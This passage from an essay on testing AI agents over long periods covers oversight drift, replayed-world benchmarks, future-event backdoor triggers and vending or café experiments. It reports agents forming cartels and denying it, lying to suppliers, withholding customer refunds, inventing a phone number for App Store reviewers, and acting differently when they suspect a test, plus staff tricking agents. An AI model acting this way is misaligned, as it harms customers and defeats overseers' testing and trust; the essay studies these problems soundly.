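People who use an agent also form habits about how closely they watch it. The best data on this are from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, the agent asks permission before each action, but users can let it proceed without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

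Interruptions also became more common, which suggests that the change was not simply vigilance wearing off. New users stopped the agent in about 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), and experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic argues that users had changed their method, because someone who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder's news report on the study, is more sceptical and stresses that experienced users do not intervene much more often. They still leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted.

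Many interruptions aren't oversight, either. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, about 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough to continue alone. If the mix is similar for experienced users, they correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns. An interruption is evidence that somebody was present, but not of how many bad actions went unnoticed.

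The users who reached 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. Anthropic's curves include only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day.

As a made-up example, suppose trusting users auto-approve 45% of their sessions, cautious users auto-approve 10%, and nobody changes. If 30% of new users are trusting, the overall rate is 20.5%. If cautious users leave until 90% of the remaining users are trusting, the rate rises to 41.5%. These rates roughly match Anthropic's figures, even though no user became less careful. To rule out this explanation, an analyst would have to follow the same people over time, or check whether those who later reached 750 sessions already behaved differently in their first 50.

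Anthropic mentions other explanations, including that experienced users take on harder tasks and that new users start with the default setting. Among its own staff, by contrast, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These figures are grouped by date, not by each user's experience, so better models probably account for part of the fall.

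Anthropic's reading seems plausible for programmers, who can check results instead of steps by running the code to see whether it works. But Anthropic warns that the shift may be slower or take a different form where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. The owner of the homeware shop can't test an order the way a programmer tests code, so if she stops reading the orders, she may not notice a mistake until the wrong goods arrive.

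### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, a model known for its warm manner, from ChatGPT. Some people had been talking to GPT-4o for more than a year. Many complained publicly, and some described it as losing a friend or partner. Within days OpenAI restored access for paying subscribers, but it retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

Smaller episodes of this kind had happened before. Kirk and colleagues cite press reports of grief after a companion app shut down in 2023, and their own goodbye task is the closest thing to an experiment on such a loss. But their participants were paid, knew the study would last four weeks, and had spent at most a few hours with the model. GPT-4o's users had chosen it, had made it part of their lives over months, and had no reason to expect to lose it that day.

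A language model asked to play a user upset about losing a chatbot would have written a convincing complaint, but OpenAI would not have learned from it how many people would be upset, or that they would find each other online and press for the model's return. The simulated user would not have spent a year using the chatbot or had any fellow users. The real users were reactive parties in the full sense of the term, because their reaction led OpenAI to change its plans.

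The protests are poor evidence of how common such attachment was. People who didn't mind the change had no reason to post, and some who complained may have just preferred GPT-4o's writing. But the episode did show that enough people were attached to make a large company reverse a product decision.

### Whether a simulator could stand in for the wait

A reasonable reply to all this is that the trials have now been run, so testers could fit a simulator to the results and skip the wait next time. For ratings, the statistical model that Kirk and colleagues used is already close to one. Leaving out topic and memory, it has the form

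rating(i, s) = b₀ + f(λ) + b₁·s + b₂·λ·s + uᵢ + vᵢ·s + noise

where s is the session number and f(λ) is a curve that allows moderate warmth to score highest. The terms uᵢ and vᵢ give each person i their own starting level and their own rate of change. A tester can draw a thousand pairs of u and v, choose a dose, and generate a thousand simulated months in a second.

A developer with such a simulator could score the warmth of a new version of a similar chatbot, place it on the λ scale and predict how British adults would rate it over four weeks of short daily conversations. Within that range, the forecast would be better than a one-session test, and the developer could check it with a small trial.

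It has no data past session 20. If the gap in engagement keeps closing by 0.36 points per session, it disappears around session 32, and by session 60, after twelve weeks, people find the cold versions about 10 points more engaging. If the gap instead shrinks by a constant percentage, it also starts at 11 points and reaches 4 at session 20, but the warm versions are still half a point ahead at session 60. The two curves are only about 1 point apart at session 10, and the trial's margin of error on the average gap was about 2 points, so it would be hard to choose between them from these data. The long-run answer would come from the assumption, as with the guessed activation energy for a chip.

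Other limits are harder to quantify. The trial recruited volunteers from the general population and monitored their welfare, and Kirk and colleagues warn that more vulnerable users may come to explicit harm. The data probably include few such users, so the simulator would too. The trial also covered only light use. In a later analysis, Anthropic reports that people use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week. That is about four hours per working day, more than Kirk's participants spent with their model in the whole month.

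To test an agent, a simulated user has to say things, approve things and overlook things, not just give ratings. A language model could be told what week it is and how attached to act, but somebody would have to compare its behaviour with that of real users in that week. The simulators discussed earlier did not accurately represent real people even in single service tasks. Since models, products and public attitudes keep changing, a simulator fitted to the users of 2025 will need new trials to stay accurate.

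### What to measure, and for how long

The disagreements between the trials suggest taking baselines before first use, after the first session, and at the end of the first week. Otherwise, first impressions can't be separated from later drift. Liking and wanting need separate questions, since they moved in opposite directions in Kirk's trial. Some measures should also record behavior, such as whether people come back after an outage or spend their own time saying goodbye.

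Supervision is harder to observe from logs. A developer can record how long users take to approve a request and how often they change it, but the most direct measure is the share of mistakes they catch. With users' agreement, the developer can occasionally plant a harmless mistake, such as an order for 400 candles instead of 40, and cancel it if nobody objects. Experienced users who approve fewer steps than new users but catch as many of these mistakes are supervising differently, while those who catch fewer are supervising less effectively.

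New users should join in stages, to separate the effects of their experience with the agent from those of changes in the product. On any given date, users in their first and twelfth weeks are then using the same version of the agent during the same events, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the relationship. The comparison still has to account for people who left before week twelve, and their early behaviour should be studied as closely as that of the people who stayed.

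Kirk's memory arm also suggests testing whether the change is in the users, the records, or both by pairing new and long-standing users with both fresh and accumulated records.

| | Fresh record | Record from three months of use |
|---|---|---|
| **New user** | The ordinary short test | The synthetic state that testers can write today |
| **User in the third month** | Shows what the person has come to expect or overlook | The real long-run state |

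If the two cells in the right-hand column give similar results for a hazard, testers can keep writing histories for it. If the results differ, the difference is the error that comes from pairing a written history with a user who hasn't lived through it. Testers can't safely hand one person's private messages to a new user, so this comparison works best with shared business records or an invented record that resembles the real one.

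The length of the study depends on the claim. A claim about users in their sixth month requires observing some users in their sixth month, because the earlier weeks would not have shown that the effect would fade by day 21 or that distress would rise in the last week. It also helps to give participants different end dates and to tell some of them their date only shortly beforehand. If distress rises only among participants who know the end is near, it is a reaction to the ending.

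Drift may not show up in an average, because the mean can stay level while some users become more attached and others lose interest. Each person's trend is therefore worth plotting. For the shop owner, the most useful measure might be how long she takes to approve each request. If that falls from forty seconds in January to three in June, and the orders are just as complicated, she has probably stopped reading them, even if she would say in a survey that she checks every one.

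## Events that have not happened yet

Outside events, such as a port closing, a bank failing or a regulator changing a form, tend to happen all at once, whereas users change gradually enough for researchers to follow them week by week. Testers have recordings only of past events, but replaying these works well as long as the model hasn't been exposed to their outcomes.

A language model is trained on text up to a cutoff date, and that text may include the outcome of any earlier event. The useful events to replay are therefore those between the cutoff and today, because testers can look up the outcomes but the training text doesn't contain them. If a model's cutoff was four months ago, testers have four months of public events to use. They can only get a fifth month by waiting, because those events have not happened yet. A shop's private sales records stay useful for longer, since they were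 presumably never in the training text.

### Eight jobs in a recorded spring

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReLiveGym*, gave agents jobs that last from two weeks to two months and ran them in a replayed world. They collected real news articles, market prices, company filings and Reddit posts, all from after 1 March 2026, which is later than the known cutoff of every model they tested. They also recorded Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, so that the price of a bet works as a rough probability. A run goes like this:

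1. The agent receives its instructions, the scoring rule, the end date and a spending limit.
2. When it searches the news or looks up a price, it gets only what was public at that moment on the simulated clock.
3. The clock stands still while the agent works and moves only when it waits. An agent that sleeps for six hours wakes up six hours later in the recording.
4. A program compares what the agent delivered, and when, with what really happened.

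The table gives the highest average score that any of the eight models reached on each job. Each job is scored out of 100 but has its own scoring rule, so the rows aren't comparable.

| Job | Length | What the agent must do | Best average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout news | 4 weeks | Warn of a sharp price move on Polymarket before it starts | 17 |
| Forecasts | 31 days | Keep probabilities up to date for 60 questions | 34 |
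| Resolution | 45 days | Notice from the news that a question has been settled | 20 |
| Popularity | 30 days | Pick Reddit posts that will attract many comments | 65 |
| Daily digest | 30 days | Deliver ten popular posts from the day before | 100 |
| Price check | 14 days | Report three prices every hour | 100 |
| Filings | 2 months | Enter companies' new financial reports in a web form | 85 |
| Broker account | 14 days | Place protective orders and answer demands for funds in time | 90 |

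The models were fairly cheap ones, such as GPT-5.6 luna and Claude Haiku 4.5. Jin and colleagues left out stronger models from the same families when a cheaper one had already used up $20 in a single run. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the best available agents would do, and the patterns in how agents failed are more useful.

Scores depended heavily on how an agent decided when to wake up. In one set-up it chose how long to sleep, in another it wrote a small program to watch for changes and wake it, and in a third it followed a schedule that it could add to. On the filings job, GPT-5.6 terra scored 23 when it chose its own sleep and 83 on a schedule. On the forecasting job, the same model scored 34 with a watching program and −5 on a schedule, worse than giving the same average probability for every question. Agents on a schedule woke most often, and each time they tended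 to push their forecasts closer to certainty.

A one-week test would have found nothing wrong with one Claude Haiku run. The agent delivered its daily digest normally for a week, then slept for three weeks and tried to hand in all the remaining digests on the last day, contrary to its instructions. Other runs went badly from the start and stayed that way. On the popularity job, a Qwen agent that woke every twelve hours scored 5.5, compared with 38 for runs in which the agent woke every six hours. Agents that chose how long to sleep mostly kept to the interval they had picked at the beginning.

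Jin and colleagues also measured how much of the difference in scores came from the model, the waking method, the combination of the two, and repeated runs of the same set-up. Among the five strongest models on each job, repetition accounted for the largest share of the variance on all eight jobs. This was true even on the resolution job, where the choice of model explained 44%. Part of the variation between repeated runs is luck with individual alerts, which would average out over more days. The rest comes from habits that one run picks up and another doesn't, and extending the same run won't average those out.

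This result comes from three to six runs per set-up and at most three stretches of time per job, so the shares are approximate. But only replay could have produced it, because every run had the same events. In a live deployment, a bad month might be due to the events, the model or that particular run, and there is only one run to look at.

### What a world that ignores the agent leaves out

The method rests on the assumption that the world evolves in the same way whether or not the agent is watching. For the news, prices and posts, the transition given earlier shrinks to

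x(t+1) = f( x(t), e(t) )

with the agent's action a(t) and other people's reactions r(t) both gone. That is reasonable for an agent that reads the news for one person. It lets testers study missed deadlines, forgotten instructions, overspending, and slowness to notice that something has changed. In the broker job, for instance, the broker twice raises the funds it requires, and the agent has to keep up.

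The assumption rules out any hazard that depends on how people respond to the agent's actions. If thousands of people followed the agent's Reddit recommendations, the recommended posts would attract comments that the recording doesn't contain. A trader large enough to move the market would have the same problem. In the broker job the agent doesn't trade, which keeps the assumption true but removes the riskiest thing a broker's agent could do.

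Leaving people out can also make a failure look worse than it would be. Nobody in the recording was waiting for the digest that Claude Haiku stopped sending. A real reader would probably have complained within a day or two, which might have shortened the gap from three weeks to two days. But the reader might also have stopped opening the digest by then. Replay can show that an agent stops sending messages, but how long the gap lasts in real use depends on the person receiving them.

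One of the remedies that worked relies on the same assumption. Jin and colleagues started three agents at once, accepted only the output of whichever had done best so far, and dropped the weaker ones early. This raised scores on the popularity job for both models they tried, at about 1.6 times the cost. The method is possible because the posts' popularity can be checked later and doesn't depend on which agent picked them. Three agents negotiating with the same supplier would interfere with each other's results.

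Some of the events in ReLiveGym are invented. The trades in the broker account are synthetic, and the interruptions to the price feeds are modelled on the exchanges' public records of past interruptions. This seems harmless, since an outage is much the same whatever its date. The difficult cases are events whose content nobody can supply.

### Two systems that no present test can separate

Suppose two AI systems respond identically to every input that testers can build today, but differ on some input that will become available only in the future. Every test that anyone can run today gives the same result for both, so a developer cannot tell from test scores which of the two they have.

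The logic is correct and almost trivial, but it leaves open whether an input like j can exist. Testers can type any sentence, including next spring's headlines, but they don't know which sentences those will be. Guessing is hopeless because a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 4 × 10^51 strings of twelve words.

But B can't have learned to respond to that event in particular either, because its training ended before the event. It can only respond to some general property, such as a date later than its cutoff, an unfamiliar name, or a story that conflicts with what it knows. Invented events can have those properties too. If a share p of plausible invented events would set off the different behaviour, the chance that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − p)^n. For 50 tests, that chance is about 0.5% if p is 10%, but about 95% if p is one in a thousand.

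The argument is therefore strongest when p is practically zero, which requires B to tell real events from invented ones. An agent with web access might do this by looking the event up. Testers can forge one article, but they would struggle to forge the thousands of other pages that mention a real election result. A person who planted the behaviour could also make it depend on a message signed with a secret cryptographic key. An agent that can run code could check the signature, and testers could not fake it.

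### Where such a difference could come from

Most published examples are backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trainer plants and a particular cue triggers. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) recounts how Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave helpfully in evaluation and harmfully when a cue, such as the current year in the instructions, indicated deployment. *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, a 2024 paper by Price and colleagues, concerns the more demanding version, in which the cue is a future event.

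A date is a weak form of the problem, because anyone can type one. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) describes training pairs that are identical except for the year. The model learns to write a harmless database query if the year is "2025", but to add a command that deletes the table of users if it is "2026". A tester who thinks of changing the year finds this at once. The dangerous value of the Patriot's clock was similarly easy to enter once somebody suspected it.

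Differences can also arise without anyone planting them. Developers train and test models on material from before the cutoff, so nothing directly shapes how a model handles later events. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) found that models were much less careful with dangerous requests phrased about the past than about the future. But that difference comes from the wording, which testers can change at any time. Accidental differences seem likely to show up with invented events as well, because training would not have taught the model to react only to real ones.

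The more worrying route is a model that behaves well when it thinks it is being tested. For such a model, a recent event that it can verify is good evidence that the test is over. A model's belief that it is in a simulation can already be a factor in its decisions. Lukas Petersson is a co-founder of Andon Labs, a company that puts AI agents in charge of real and simulated businesses. His talk *Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a simulated vending business in which Anthropic's model Fable considered not refunding a customer for a faulty item because the customer was simulated. Training would have to go further to produce a model that waits for real news before it misbehaves, and none of these examples shows such a model.

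The argument also applies only to tests of behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoored model released by Price and colleagues, which repeats a hateful sentence whenever a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The detection method ranked a cluster of similar phrases first, such as "you are now deployed", though none of them set off the backdoor. For another model, whose trigger was a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. An investigator could therefore learn roughly what a trigger is about without having the trigger itself. Both triggers were planted and had a clear theme, however, and it is uncertain whether "anything true that happens after the cutoff" would leave as clear a trace.

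Waiting doesn't answer the argument either, because two systems that agree on everything up to the end of 2027 may still differ in 2028. The same is true of two human employees. The mere possibility of such a difference is therefore a poor reason to delay a release. It is a better reason if there is some way the difference could have arisen, for example if outsiders could have tampered with the training data, or if the model often mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test. Without such a reason, testing an agent on varied invented events probably gives good evidence of how it handles surprises of a known kind.

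### What ten days of waiting cost

Testers who wait for a real event spend both money and time. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 took a simple breathing-exercise app through Apple's App Store review. The agent wrote the app, published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted everything in about 45 minutes, and Apple's decision came ten days later.

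The experiment cost about $1,000. Development and submission came to $25, and the rest, an average of about $4 an hour over ten days, paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had decided. Partway through, without being prompted, the agent handed the checks to subagents and shortened its daily notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

Kapoor and colleagues think that changes to the set-up could cut that spending by a factor of ten, and the ReLiveGym figures also suggest that large savings are possible. GPT-5.6 terra delivered a month of perfect digests for $5.73 when it was triggered on a schedule, and for $0.27 when it wrote a program to do the monitoring. However, such a program could not have shortened the wait in Apple's queue.

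After the wait, Apple approved the app, even though its sound switch did nothing and the agent had given the reviewers an invented phone number. Kapoor and colleagues point out that they never saw how the agent would handle a real objection, because the reviewers raised none. A tester could find that out in an afternoon by writing twenty rejection letters modelled on real ones. But the tester couldn't learn from those letters that a reviewer would let an invented phone number through.

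The only avoidable human intervention came during the review, when the agent lost track of where it had stored its login details and had to ask for help. The fault was in the agent's own records, so a simulated clock with an invented review queue might have exposed it before the real submission. Kapoor and colleagues did hold two dry runs first, but they stopped both before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers, so neither included a long wait.

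### One café, two managers

Live running also makes it harder to compare two models, because they may not meet the same events. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm where people make the coffee and an agent called Mona does nearly everything else, including hiring staff and ordering stock. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ran it first. According to Petersson, it lost 6,000 (he doesn't name the currency) in a few months and agreed to a customer's request for a 99% discount. Andon Labs then replaced it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which seemed to do better and was harder to manipulate.

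Gemini, however, had managed the café while newspapers were writing about it, and GPT-5.5 took over in quieter months. The change in profit after the switch is

(GPT-5.5's effect − Gemini's effect) + (effect of the quiet months − effect of the launch)

and the accounts contain only the total. Suppose, to invent some figures, that profit rose by 200 a day. GPT-5.5 might be 300 a day better in months that were 100 worse for business, or it might be 50 a day worse in months that were 250 better. It isn't even clear which way the launch biased the comparison. Publicity brings in customers, but it also brings people who want to see whether they can trick the AI, and it makes demand hard to predict when ordering stock. Petersson himself says that the two are hard to compare.

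Sales figures have the same problem. AP's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026) put sales at more than $5,700 between the opening in mid-April and its report in May. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days the AI cost at least as much to run as the café took in. This could reflect worse management or fading curiosity about a café run by an AI. It could also be partly chance, since the ReLiveGym results show that even two runs of the same model through the same events can turn out very differently.

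Andon Labs could have alternated the two models week by week, in random order, so that both ran during some of the publicity and some of the quieter weeks. Each would then have inherited the other's stock, staff and promises, but that is probably a smaller problem than unequal publicity. Repeating the experiment later would not help much. Kapoor and colleagues warn that results from the same live evaluation run a year apart are not comparable, because the information available online has changed.

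Petersson's own answer is to copy a real deployment at a chosen moment and continue the copy in simulation. One of Andon Labs' radio stations, run by Gemini, had agreed to play a song closely associated with Nazi marches. The company copied the station as it stood at that moment and gave the same request to four models, 25 times each. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused. Repeating the request let Andon Labs estimate how often each model agrees, although a model that refused all 25 times could still agree up to about 11% of the time.

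This method keeps the real event and the real history, so all four models faced the same situation. Petersson says agents in such copies are much less likely to suspect they are in a simulation, especially in the first few turns. His on-stage demonstration is weak evidence for this, because it consisted mainly of asking the agent whether it thought it was in one. The longer the copy runs, the more it depends on simulated customers, which have the same faults as the simulated users in the customer service studies.

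### Replay, invention or a live run

The choice depends on which part of an event is unknown. In the homeware shop example, suppose a new consumer law takes effect next July.

Replay is the best way to start testing whether an agent notices a change in the rules. Testers can pick a law that changed after the model's cutoff and feed the agent the real announcements in order, among all the other news of those weeks. They should repeat the test many times, because runs differ so much, and include the long uneventful stretches in which an agent may stop checking for changes. The method fails if the model's training data already covered the change, or if the agent's own behaviour would have altered later events.

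Invented laws are better than past ones for testing how the agent handles variety, because past laws are few and next July's may not resemble any of them. Testers can write one law that contradicts the shop's refund policy, one with a vague definition, and one that a supplier misreports, and check whether the agent asks the owner for help when the text is unclear. If it does so for forty laws of different kinds, it will probably do so for the real one, unless testers have some reason to think it treats real events differently. Testers also need invented events to rehearse disasters safely.

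Neither method can supply the actual wording of the law, how courts and suppliers interpret it, or the mistakes it makes possible. For those, the shop has to run the agent live through July, with the owner approving anything the law affects. A program should track the date so that the shop doesn't pay for the agent to keep checking it. If the owner also wants to know whether a newer model would do better, July is a bad month to switch, since any change in the results could come from the law.

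The shop should save everything the agent saw that month, along with when it saw each item. By August the law is a past event, and testers can replay the saved record to any model whose training ended before the announcement.

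## Customers, rivals and other agents that adapt

The saved record of July works as a test because the law is the same whichever agent the shop uses. But a rival's prices in that record were responses to the agent the shop was using then, so testers have to simulate the rival to try a new agent.

A simulated rival follows a rule that the tester picked or that comes from the language model playing the part. A real rival may also follow a rule for a while, but it drops that rule when something else works better. A good test result therefore shows that the agent can handle one guess at the rival's strategy, and even a correct guess can go out of date.

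### A year of candle prices

Suppose two shops sell the same candle, which costs each of them $6. Every week each shop charges either $10 or $9, and 100 people buy one candle each. If the prices are equal, the customers split evenly. Otherwise 90 of them go to the cheaper shop. An agent runs one of the shops, and this is its weekly profit:

| | Rival charges $10 | Rival charges $9 |
|---|---|---|
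| **Agent charges $10** | $200 | $40 |
| **Agent charges $9** | $270 | $150 |

If the agent keeps one price for 52 weeks against a rival that starts at $10, the agent's profit for the year depends on how the rival adapts.

| Rival's behaviour | Agent always charges $10 | Agent always charges $9 |
|---|---|---|
| Never changes its price | $10,400 | $14,040 |
| Copies the agent's price from the week before | $10,400 | $7,920 |
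| Tries $9 in week 5 and keeps whichever price earned it more | $2,720 | $8,280 |

A tester who simulated only a rival with a fixed price would choose the agent that charges $9. Against a rival that copies prices, that agent earns $2,480 less than one that stays at $10. But the agent that stays at $10 does very badly against a rival that experiments, because in week 5 the rival finds that it can take most of the customers without the agent responding.

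The agent's success can also change the rivals it meets. Suppose a chain uses the agent in many towns, with one rival in each. A share q of the rivals have learned to copy prices, and the rest stay at $10. After the first week, charging $9 earns an average of 270(1 − q) + 150q, or 270 − 120q. Charging $10 earns 200 against either kind of rival. Undercutting is therefore better until q reaches 70/120, about 58%.

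If 10% of rivals copy prices when the developer runs the test, undercutting earns $258 a week and looks clearly right. If 80% copy a year later, undercutting earns only $174 a week, and the agent should have stayed at $10. The agent hasn't changed, and the original test was accurate. Losing 90 customers out of 100 gives a rival good reason to start copying, so undercutting itself probably increased the share of rivals that copy.

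### The same business in simulation and in an office

The best-known comparison between a simulated deployment and a real one involves vending machines. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the simulated version, in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for one simulated year. It finds suppliers, haggles by email, stocks the machine and sets prices, and its score is the money it has at the end. Sales depend on things like price, weekday, season and weather.

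Models have become good at Vending-Bench. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averages $15,515. xAI's Grok 4.3 averaged $35, but its successor, Grok 4.7, reached $10,537.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that an agent ran a small, real shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7. Its net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800, according to the newsletter AI Central's *AI Runs the Store*.

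Claudius's customers could talk to it on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and they used this in ways that sales formulas don't include. One employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, which started a fashion for metal objects, and Claudius sold them below cost because it quoted prices without checking. Others talked it into giving them discount codes and free items. When someone pointed out that an employee discount made little sense because nearly all the customers were employees, Claudius announced that it would abolish the codes, but Anthropic reports that it was offering them again within days.

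Andon Labs used what it learned from real vending machines to improve the simulation. Vending-Bench 2 includes late deliveries, suppliers that try bait-and-switch tactics, and unhappy customers who demand refunds. This makes it a better test of how an AI handles tricks that people have already tried, but future customers may think of others.

Comparing the $200 loss in the office with the five-figure balance in the simulation still doesn't fairly measure the gap between the two settings, because they differed in many other ways.

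| | Vending-Bench 2 | Project Vend, first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Many, including the newest | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Length | One simulated year | About one real month |
| Runs | Five or six per model | One |
| Customers | A sales formula, plus complaints | Anthropic staff, who tried to make the agent misbehave |
| Suppliers | Simulated, some of them dishonest | Andon Labs, posing as a wholesaler |

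The last row limits what the live shop can show, because Claudius's email tool could not send real emails. The agent dealt with real customers but never with real wholesalers, so Project Vend provides evidence about how buyers adapt to an agent and almost none about how sellers do.

### Better models and tired customers

The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius also got a customer database, a display of what each item had cost, and instructions to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as its chief executive. Anthropic reported in a December 2025 post, also titled *Project Vend*, that weeks with a loss had largely disappeared.

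Anthropic thinks the new procedures made one of the biggest differences, but it says its staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. As with the Stockholm café, the accounts can't separate the effect of a better agent from that of less determined customers.

Staff also kept trying to trick Claudius. An engineer got both agents to agree to lock in a price for onions to be bought in January, a kind of contract that a 1958 US law bans. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, another employee claimed without evidence that a whole department supported his choice. Claudius ended up announcing that a member of staff had been elected the real chief executive.

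Concessions to customers also changed form. After Seymour Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. An evaluator who measured concessions only by discounts would have reported a large improvement.

As tricks became rare at Anthropic, the company gave the vending-machine agent to the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*. A reporter who took part describes what happened in *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*, published in Hebrew by Globes. At first only a handful of employees could message the agent, and it stuck to its rules. Then the newspaper let in almost 70 journalists. One persuaded it, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it started giving goods away. Another told it that it was breaking a company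 rule he had made up. The machine lost more than $1,000.

Group size alone could explain much of the difference between the handful and the 70. Suppose each person has a 3% chance of finding a trick that works. The chance that at least one person finds a trick is 14% with five people and 88% with seventy, and in a shared channel everyone else can then copy the trick. A pilot with a few polite users is therefore weak evidence of how a launch will go, even if the users are real.

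Andon Labs has since put an agent in charge of a physical shop. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a San Francisco store with two employees, a $100,000 budget and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. The agent, Luna, runs on a Claude model. In September 2026, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a local reporter's account of a shop with no customers that was losing money fast. Rent alone is about $250 a day, compared with the $2 daily fee in Vending-Bench, so the shop may be losing money because customers stayed away, not because they outwitted the agent.

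### Cartels in the simulated street

Simulation has also revealed behaviour that could not occur in the office shop, where Claudius had no competitor. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each has its own score. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel there that raised the price of bottled water to $3. The model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so.

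In one set of games between competing AI models, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost them $1.50 a bottle, for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol at once cut its own price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so the next day it charged $2.14 too. Sol then asked the game's management to punish Opus. Over these games, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with competitors, Sol broke two, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, broke one.

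The Arena avoids part of the guessing problem because the competitors are other models that react, but the tester still has to invent the customers and the management. Opus lost every water sale over a one-cent price difference. Real tourists at a row of machines would probably not compare prices so carefully, so cheating on the agreement would be less profitable. The management accepted complaints but never acted on them. A real landlord or competition authority might, which would change how profitable a cartel was.

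A cartel result for one model doesn't carry over to the next. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. According to Andon Labs, Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times, rejected it each time and never took part. But it played against GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, which did not collude either, so some of the change may be due to its opponents. The absence of secret agreements also doesn't guarantee low prices. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) reports that even simple pricing algorithms can make things more expensive.

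Suppliers in the simulation raise a similar difficulty. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window when it wrote the statement, or if its reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose. By that standard, Opus 5.5 lied when it told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00 for a soda when it was paying $1.35. The supplier matched the invented price.

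This is good evidence that the model will lie in a negotiation if nothing stops it, but poor evidence that lying works. A real wholesaler may know what its competitors charge, and if it catches a buyer bluffing, it can refuse to believe the buyer's next claim or start with a higher quote. An agent that seems to negotiate very well over a simulated year might have a bad reputation by the end of a real year.

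### Refusing a refund to a simulated customer

Models have also cheated simulated customers. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired Snickers bar and then did not pay. In its year-end review, the model listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes and put the savings at hundreds of dollars, according to Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models.

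This warning about how such an agent would treat real customers is hard to interpret because, in the case Petersson described, Anthropic's Fable considered withholding a refund on the grounds that the customer was simulated. If that was its real reason, the model might have paid a real customer. But the simulation might have been an excuse, and the model might have kept a real customer's money too.

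Suppose model A refuses 40% of valid refunds when it treats the customer as simulated and 2% when it treats the customer as real. In the test it treats 90% of customers as simulated, so it refuses about 36% of valid refunds. Model B also refuses about 36%, whether it treats the customer as simulated or real, so the test's refusal rate doesn't distinguish the two models.

Suppose model A mistakes 5% of customers in a real shop for simulated ones. It would then refuse about 4% of valid refund requests, while model B would still refuse 36%. The test result doesn't show whether the shop would have a minor problem or would cheat about a third of the customers who complain.

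Even model A's 4% depends on it recognising that real people are real, which models sometimes fail to do. In the AI Village, a project that runs agents on the real internet, Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that it was "Day 274, December 31st, 2025 in this simulation". The date was right, but it was not in a simulation. If the share of real customers that model A mistakes for simulated ones rose from 5% to 50%, it would refuse 21% of valid refunds.

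Good results can mislead in the same way, because a model that suspects a test may pay every refund in the expectation that someone will check. Testers can learn more from matched cases that differ only in how real the customer appears, for instance with and without a photograph of the item, a past order and a plausible delay between messages. If refusals fall sharply as the customer becomes more convincing, the simulation's overall refusal rate is a bad forecast. The result would still be useful, because it would show that the model's honesty depends on who it thinks the customer is.

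Petersson takes the results seriously despite the artificial setting. According to Inc. Russia, he argues that people generally know the difference between a game and real life, but nobody has shown that current models do. This seems like a good reason to investigate, though it doesn't supply the missing rate.

### Twenty people trying to break six agents

A live study can include people who change their approach when something fails. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents using OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to memory, tools and messaging. Each agent ran round the clock on its own virtual machine. It had an owner, an email account and access to a Discord chat, and it could edit any file in its workspace, including its own instructions. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

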